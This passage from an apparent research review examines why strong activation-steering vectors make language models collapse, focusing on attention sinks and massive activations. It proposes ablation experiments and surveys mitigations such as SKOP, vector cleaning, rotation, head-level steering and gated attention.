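Strength alone therefore can't explain why a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 broke the same model. The developers who ran these tests in 2023 had no explanation. One likely reason is that the wedding vector came from a pair of longer phrases and covered several positions of an eight-word prompt, so it overwrote much of what the model had to continue. The "Anger" vector covered only a small part of a longer prompt. The difference in direction between the two vectors may also have mattered.

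When the last token of a prompt isn't steered, its query starts out normal and can still attend to the sink. Steering every token removes that protection, but it also dilutes the input to every MLP. The model's tolerance for a few huge additions is therefore consistent with the breakdown coming from either attention or the MLPs.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Repeating Cheng and colleagues' method at steering strengths past collapse could measure the role of attention. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from attacks that trap models in endless reasoning without any steering vector. Moving abnormal attention back toward its usual range reduced the looping in five model families, even though the method didn't suppress repetition directly. Attention can therefore help keep a loop going, and it might do so in a steered model even if something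 else started the loop.

The cleanest version would start with ordinary written text and measure how well the steered model predicts each next token. Generated text would complicate the test, because once a model starts looping, even its unsteered attention on that text may be abnormal. Four runs on the same text would be enough:

- The unsteered model, with loss $\mathcal{L}_0$.
- The steered model, with loss $\mathcal{L}_s$.
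- The steered model with attention weights from the unsteered run, with loss $\mathcal{L}_f$.
- The unsteered model with attention weights from the steered run, with loss $\mathcal{L}_a$.

They give two estimates of attention's share of the damage:

$$S_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_s-\mathcal{L}_f}{\mathcal{L}_s-\mathcal{L}_0}, \qquad S_{\text{alone}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_a-\mathcal{L}_0}{\mathcal{L}_s-\mathcal{L}_0}$$

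$S_{\text{remove}}$ is the share of the damage that disappears when attention returns to normal, and $S_{\text{alone}}$ is the share that abnormal attention causes by itself. If both are close to 1, attention explains most of the damage, and if both are close to 0, it explains little. A high $S_{\text{remove}}$ with a low $S_{\text{alone}}$ would mean that abnormal attention does harm mainly when combined with steered values. The reverse would mean that attention and the other routes can each break the model on their own.

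Even if attention causes a large share of the breakdown, correcting it might not make the text usable. In Deng's experiment, perplexity rose from 14.97 to 80,186, which equals an increase in loss of about 8.6. If freezing attention lowered perplexity to 1,000, it would remove about half of that increase, but the model would still write nonsense.

Freezing all the weights would also restore attention to informative words, so a further run would be needed to isolate the sinks. It could give the first token its normal share of attention and let the steered logits divide the rest:

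$$a'_{i1}=a^{0}_{i1}, \qquad a'_{ij}=\left(1-a^{0}_{i1}\right)\frac{a^{s}_{ij}}{1-a^{s}_{i1}} \quad (j>1)$$

Here $a^0$ and $a^s$ are the attention weights without and with steering. If this run reduced the loss almost as much as freezing every attention weight, the disappearance of attention sinks would account for most of attention's share of the breakdown.

Restoring only the sink token's hidden state is a narrower test of whether steering damages that token's massive activation, key or value. If the sink is the first token, it's enough to leave the vector out at that position. The first token can't attend to later ones, so its hidden state then stays normal at every layer. A sink later in the text, such as a period, also takes in information from steered tokens, so its normal hidden state would have to be copied in at each layer. Either way, the queries of ordinary tokens would still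 be steered and could fail to match the sink's key.

The same runs should then measure how far freezing attention raises the strength at which generated text collapses. The choice of measure matters because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which standard checks for loops and very short outputs flagged no text, although the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Comparing feature vectors with random vectors of equal length would also show how harmful directions cause damage. If the feature vectors were no more harmful than the random ones once attention was frozen, their extra damage must have come through attention.

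## How can a model be steered strongly without disturbing its sinks?

Several methods let a model tolerate stronger steering, but the best evidence that attention stays in place comes from a method for vectors added to queries. It removes the parts of the vector that pull attention away from a head's usual targets. Other methods leave the sink token unsteered, clean or rotate the vector, or steer in fewer places. Some of them clearly improve the text, but most of the evidence is about output quality, so we have to work out their effect on sinks from the equations.

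### Leaving the sink token out

The simplest precaution is to add the vector at every token position except the sink, which protects the sink token's massive activation, key and value. LLaMA2-7B often has a second sink at the first period or newline, so one has to find the sinks before steering. One unsteered run is enough to find them, because after the emergence layer a sink token's norm is many times the median. Before that layer the norms look ordinary, so steering at an earlier layer requires doing this run in advance.

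Leaving the steering vector off the sink token barely weakens the steering, because later tokens receive little from the sink. Skipping the sink helps most when the vector is added before the layer where the massive activation emerges. After that layer, the benefit is small because even a strong vector rotates the sink's activation by only a few degrees.

Steering only the generated tokens leaves the prompt's hidden states unchanged, including the first token's. Gao and colleagues found that two models tolerated at least ten times as much steering this way as when every prompt token received the vector. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) also steered only response tokens, adding persona vectors, such as one for evil, to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The text still became incoherent as the strength grew, and did so sooner when the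 vector amplified a persona than when it suppressed one. Because the first token's hidden state was unchanged, this collapse must have come from changes at the steered tokens.

One can also steer fewer tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random subset in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic text, and steering 70% kept over three quarters of the effect on two emotions. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. However, the best strength per token was higher when they steered fewer tokens, which partly offsets the gain in fluency. Because they chose the tokens at random, the results don't show what leaving the sink unsteered contributes.

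Zhu and Zhu give a theoretical reason why a few tokens can be enough. They prove that, under certain conditions, changing one token's key and value has the same effect on attention output as adding a token to the prompt.

### Cleaning the massive coordinates

A vector computed from averages can inherit part of the sink's massive activation, which may then cancel the real sink or make ordinary tokens imitate it. One remedy is to set the vector's massive coordinates to zero. Another is to subtract its component along the sink's direction:

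$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat s)\,\hat s$$

$\hat s$ is the first token's hidden state at the steering layer, rescaled to length 1. In LLaMA2-7B, two coordinates hold almost all of the sink's norm. Subtraction removes only the part of $v$ in which these two coordinates have the same ratio as in the sink, while zeroing removes both coordinates entirely. Clipping caps the size of every coordinate, so it doesn't require knowing which ones are massive, but it leaves some contamination.

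For a clean vector, all three should change very little, but a contaminated vector can shrink a lot. Suppose a vector has a useful part of length 10 and values of −66 and −39 in the two massive coordinates. Zeroing those two values reduces the vector's length from about 77 to 10, so the user has to choose the strength again.

*GAPS* (2026) may be the closest published method to removing massive coordinates from a steering vector. It switches individual coordinates of the vector on and off during generation. One of its gates steers a coordinate only while its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. Because the gates depend on behaviour rather than on the size of activations, the method is only indirect evidence about removing massive coordinates.

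Removing the massive coordinates from a steering vector does little to protect the queries of ordinary tokens. In Phi-2, the direction that those tokens share, which probably helps them match the sink, was almost perpendicular to the first token's direction. A vector with no massive coordinates can therefore still push queries away from the sink.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a long vector lengthens the hidden state. When $r$ = 3 and the vector is at a right angle to the state, the state becomes 3.2 times as long, so the outputs of later blocks have only about a third of their usual relative weight. Rotating the state toward the target direction avoids this because it keeps the length the same.

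However, rotation doesn't keep queries matched to the sink. RMSNorm discards the state's length, so adding a perpendicular vector with $r$ = 1 gives the next attention block the same input as rotating the state by 45° toward that vector. This fits Deng's finding that rotating each layer's whole output did as much damage as plain addition, even though rotation preserved the norm.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, proposed a milder version that rotates only the part of a state lying in a chosen plane, which contains the target direction. If this part makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the state's length, rotating it by $\theta$ turns the whole state by an angle $\varphi$ given by

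$$\cos\varphi = 1-\rho^2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

For $\rho$ = 0.1, a 90° rotation within the plane turns the state by only 8°. A sink token is therefore fairly safe if the plane avoids the massive coordinates. Rotating an entire hidden state has no such limit. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, a full rotation of an ordinary token toward the first token's direction created a new sink.

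### Removing the part that moves attention

Luo and colleagues developed Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) for vectors added to queries. Such a vector $w$ shifts attention between two tokens only if it has a component along the difference between their keys. SKOP removes the components of $w$ along the differences that matter most.

First, the unsteered model processes ordinary tasks. For each head, SKOP takes the key $k_a$ of a token in the focus set, which receives 80% of the attention, and the key $k_b$ of a token outside it. It averages over many such pairs to get a second-moment matrix:

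$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big]$$

At strength $\lambda$, the expected squared change in the logit gap between the two tokens is $\lambda^2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w / d_{\text{head}}$. SKOP then finds the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, enough to account for 90% of its total, and puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$. Subtracting the vector's component along them gives

$$w' = w - U U^\top w$$

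Only the 20% of heads with the highest risk, measured by $w^\top\Sigma\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, receive the corrected vector, while the others keep the original. Calibration on 4,000 examples took less than five minutes on one GPU, and 250 examples were enough to recover much of the lost ability.

The matrix keeps the average key difference, which a covariance matrix would subtract. A sink's key is nearly constant, so in a head with a strong sink, the average difference points from the ordinary keys toward the sink's key. SKOP should therefore remove that direction early and protect the sink, although the published measurements cover whole focus sets rather than the first token alone.

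Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, running each method at the strength that had the largest effect on the target behaviour.

| Method | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Truthfulness score | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Mean-difference vector in the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0% | 14.0% |
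| Vector added to queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Rotation within a plane | 2.13 | 56.9 | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0% | 66.6% |

SKOP kept over 95% of the effect of plain query steering, and Luo and colleagues report that it cut the loss of ability by a factor of 5 to 7. Rotation also did much less harm than plain query steering, but it changed behaviour less. Small rotations could explain both the reduced harm and the weaker effect on behaviour, even if preserving the norm has no special benefit.

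The attention measurements are consistent with the scores. On ordinary tasks at $\lambda$ = 4, focus sets lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 10% of cases with SKOP and 31% without it. At $\lambda$ = 5, SKOP reduced false claims that a mathematics problem lacked information from 11% of answers to 1%. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the steered model found a hidden fact 88.2% of the time with SKOP and 72.6% without it, compared with 97.8% for the unsteered model. SKOP also raised the share of answers that followed the steered formatting instruction from 36.4% to 71.6%.

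Removing part of $w$ shortens it, and a shorter vector would also do less damage, so Luo and colleagues tested the two parts separately in the high-risk heads. The part SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss of ability. The part it removes produced little gain and 63% of the loss. When they stretched the removed part to the length of the kept part, average accuracy on two tests fell from 72.9% to 28.2%, lower than with the full vector. The removed part is therefore harmful because of its direction.

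Query steering acts only through attention, so blocking every change in attention also stops the steering. Luo and colleagues removed the main directions in which a head's keys vary, regardless of the tokens. Steering had largely disappeared once the removed directions accounted for just 20% of the variance. Residual-stream steering can also work by other routes, and Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors kept most of their effect when attention weights were frozen.

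That makes a similar correction attractive for the residual stream, although Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work. In a given head, the logit gap that a vector produces by itself between the sink and the other tokens is proportional to its dot product with

$$p = W_Q^\top\,(k_1-\bar k)$$

where $W_Q$ is the query matrix and $\bar k$ is the average ordinary key. Removing the components along $p$ for all later heads would make the vector neutral toward the sink. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a vector added at layer 15 would need up to 544 directions removed. A random vector would lose about 13% of its squared norm, or 7% of its length.

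In the earlier example of a head with a strong sink, the correction could raise the sink's share of attention from 7% to 88% at $r$ = 0.7, but at $r$ = 3 the share would still be only 11%. The correction would be approximate in practice, because later layers transform the vector and rotary position embeddings make $p$ depend on the distance between tokens.

### Steering selected heads

Izawa and colleagues traced the persona vectors to three attention heads in one layer of each model, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They found these heads by computing each head's contribution to the persona vector at the attention block's output. The same three heads ranked highest for all six personas. Zeroing the top-ranked heads in Qwen made it much harder to prompt the model into a persona and had little effect on coherence.

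They then compared five places to add a vector. For each place, they calculated the average persona score the model could reach while its coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For a humorous persona in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for adding a vector to the residual stream after the MLP. In Llama, adding a vector to the residual stream right after the attention block worked better for making the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

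A head's output passes through the output matrix into the residual stream, so steering three heads is equivalent to adding a vector to the stream. With 128 numbers per head, that vector lies in a subspace of at most 384 dimensions. The benefit therefore comes from a cleaner vector, which leaves out unrelated differences between the two sets of texts. Steering heads does not specifically protect the sinks, because later heads compute their queries from the altered stream. The sinks may still lose less attention if the cleaner vector produces the same change in behaviour at a lower strength.

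One could instead leave the most vulnerable heads unsteered. Luo and colleagues tested this with query steering at $\lambda$ = 4. Excluding the riskiest 20% of heads this way gave a truthfulness score of 58.2 and an average accuracy of 56.6%. SKOP, which steers those heads with a corrected vector, scored higher on both, at 64.1 and 62.6%.

### Subtracting high-curvature directions

Some directions in the residual stream change the output far more than others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, find the most sensitive ones from the loss $L(v)$ on a chosen first word of the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the steering vector measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. They take the 15 eigenvectors $e_i$ with the largest curvature, positive or negative, and subtract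 the vector's components along them:

$$v' = v-\sum_{i=1}^{15}(v\cdot e_i)\,e_i$$

The subtracted part accounts for only 1% to 5% of a mean-difference vector's squared norm, so the cleaned vector points in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine of at least 0.974. The subtracted share is still several times the 0.4% that 15 directions would account for in a random vector.

Azizi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering with the sharp part alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. The cleaned vector produced better text than the original in all 25 conditions they tried. The method needs only 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

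The method picks directions by their effect on the output, regardless of how large the activations there are, so a high-curvature direction need not coincide with a massive activation. High-curvature directions might act through sinks, MLPs or the unembedding. To find out, one could measure how much of each eigenvector lies in the massive coordinates or along the directions $p$. Azizi and colleagues estimated the curvature at $\alpha$ = 1, and other directions may be more sensitive near collapse.

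### Changing the sink on purpose

Experiments that adjust the sink to improve a model's answers give some idea of how sensitive the model is there. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, multiply the first token's attention weight by a factor $\gamma$ and rescale all the weights so that they still sum to one:

$$a'_{i1}=\frac{\gamma\,a_{i1}}{1+(\gamma-1)\,a_{i1}}$$

Multiplying the sink's attention weight by $\gamma$ and renormalizing is the same as adding $\ln\gamma$ to the sink's logit. If a sink has 90% of the attention, $\gamma$ = 0.5 lowers its share to 82% and raises the combined share of the other tokens from 10% to 18%.

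In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scaling attention to the first token gave larger and steadier gains than scaling attention to the second, third, middle or last token. Strengthening the sink helped the model classify film reviews as positive or negative, while weakening it helped with logic problems and questions about a passage. Individual heads also differed, and tuning $\gamma$ for selected heads raised accuracy by a relative 19.9% on classification and 4.5% on question answering.

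Steering can shift a sink much further than these adjustments do. In the example head, a neutral vector at $r$ = 1 reduces the sink's logit advantage from 8 to 5.7, equivalent to $\gamma$ ≈ 0.1. Scaling by $\gamma$ ≈ 10 would restore the sink's share. But each head and steering strength would need its own correction, and steering would still alter the values and MLP inputs.

A model can lose much of its sink attention without breaking. When Zhu and colleagues let the first token take in information from the prompt, attention to that token fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, average scores still rose by 4.7 points in Llama and 1.4 in Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL, almost all the freed attention went to the question and instructions. A steering vector may instead spread it over irrelevant tokens, so where the lost attention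 goes probably matters as much as how much is lost.

### Models with gates or learned sink logits

Some architectures let heads stay idle without a sink. In gated attention, the current token's hidden state controls how much of a head's output passes through. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports no attention sinks in models trained with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also removed most sinks by giving each head its own gate. When all heads shared one gate, 31% of them still had sinks, probably because different heads need to be idle at different times.

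A gate can fail under steering too. Suppose a sigmoid gate has an input of −5, so it lets through only 0.7% of a head's output. If the steering vector is neutral and the gate has no bias, the input shrinks to −3.5 at $r$ = 1 and −1.6 at $r$ = 3. The gate then lets through 2.8% and 17% of the output, about 4 and 25 times as much as without steering. Dilution had a similar effect in the example head with a sink, with an 8-fold and a 27-fold increase.

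OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned sink logit $b$ for each head, which appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

The head can therefore leave attention unassigned. Steering cannot shrink $b$, because $b$ doesn't depend on the hidden state. With $b$ = 8 and 100 tokens at a logit of 0, a neutral vector leaves 97% of the attention unassigned at any strength. The protection is weaker against a vector whose own query gives every ordinary token a logit of 8. The unassigned share then falls to 45% at $r$ = 0.5 and 9% at $r$ = 1, while an ordinary sink's share falls to 26% and 1%. Yang and Song's edits also changed later sink strength in GPT-OSS, so its attention still depends on the hidden states.

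Open models with gated attention include Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. In Liu's collapse tests, two Qwen3.5 models tolerated about as much steering as Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, which have no such gates. Deng's steering vectors also broke a Qwen3.5 model. If the gates removed sinks in the Qwen3.5 models, as they did in the training experiments, losing sinks can't be the only cause of collapse. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because Qwen3.5 also uses linear attention instead of softmax attention in most layers. A fair test would steer two models that differ only in whether they were trained with gates.

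### What to log during a strength sweep

A sweep is most informative if every strength uses the same prompts and texts, with an unsteered run for comparison. Fast attention code often doesn't return the weights, so a small sample with a slower implementation may be necessary. Four kinds of measurement cover the main failures:

- The sink token's norm and massive values at every layer. If they are low from the emergence layer onward, the massive activation failed to form properly. Large values in the same coordinates on ordinary tokens suggest false sinks.
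- The share of attention on the sink in each head. An average over heads can hide a loss in some heads behind a gain in others. The share on each head's original focus set, with the sink counted separately, shows whether informative tokens lose attention too.
- The attention entropy of each head. If the sink's share falls while entropy rises, attention is spreading out. If both fall, attention is probably collapsing onto another token.
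- The quality of freely generated text, including its coherence, its variety of words and its use of details from the prompt. Standard tests can miss a collapse. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably reveal the problem either.
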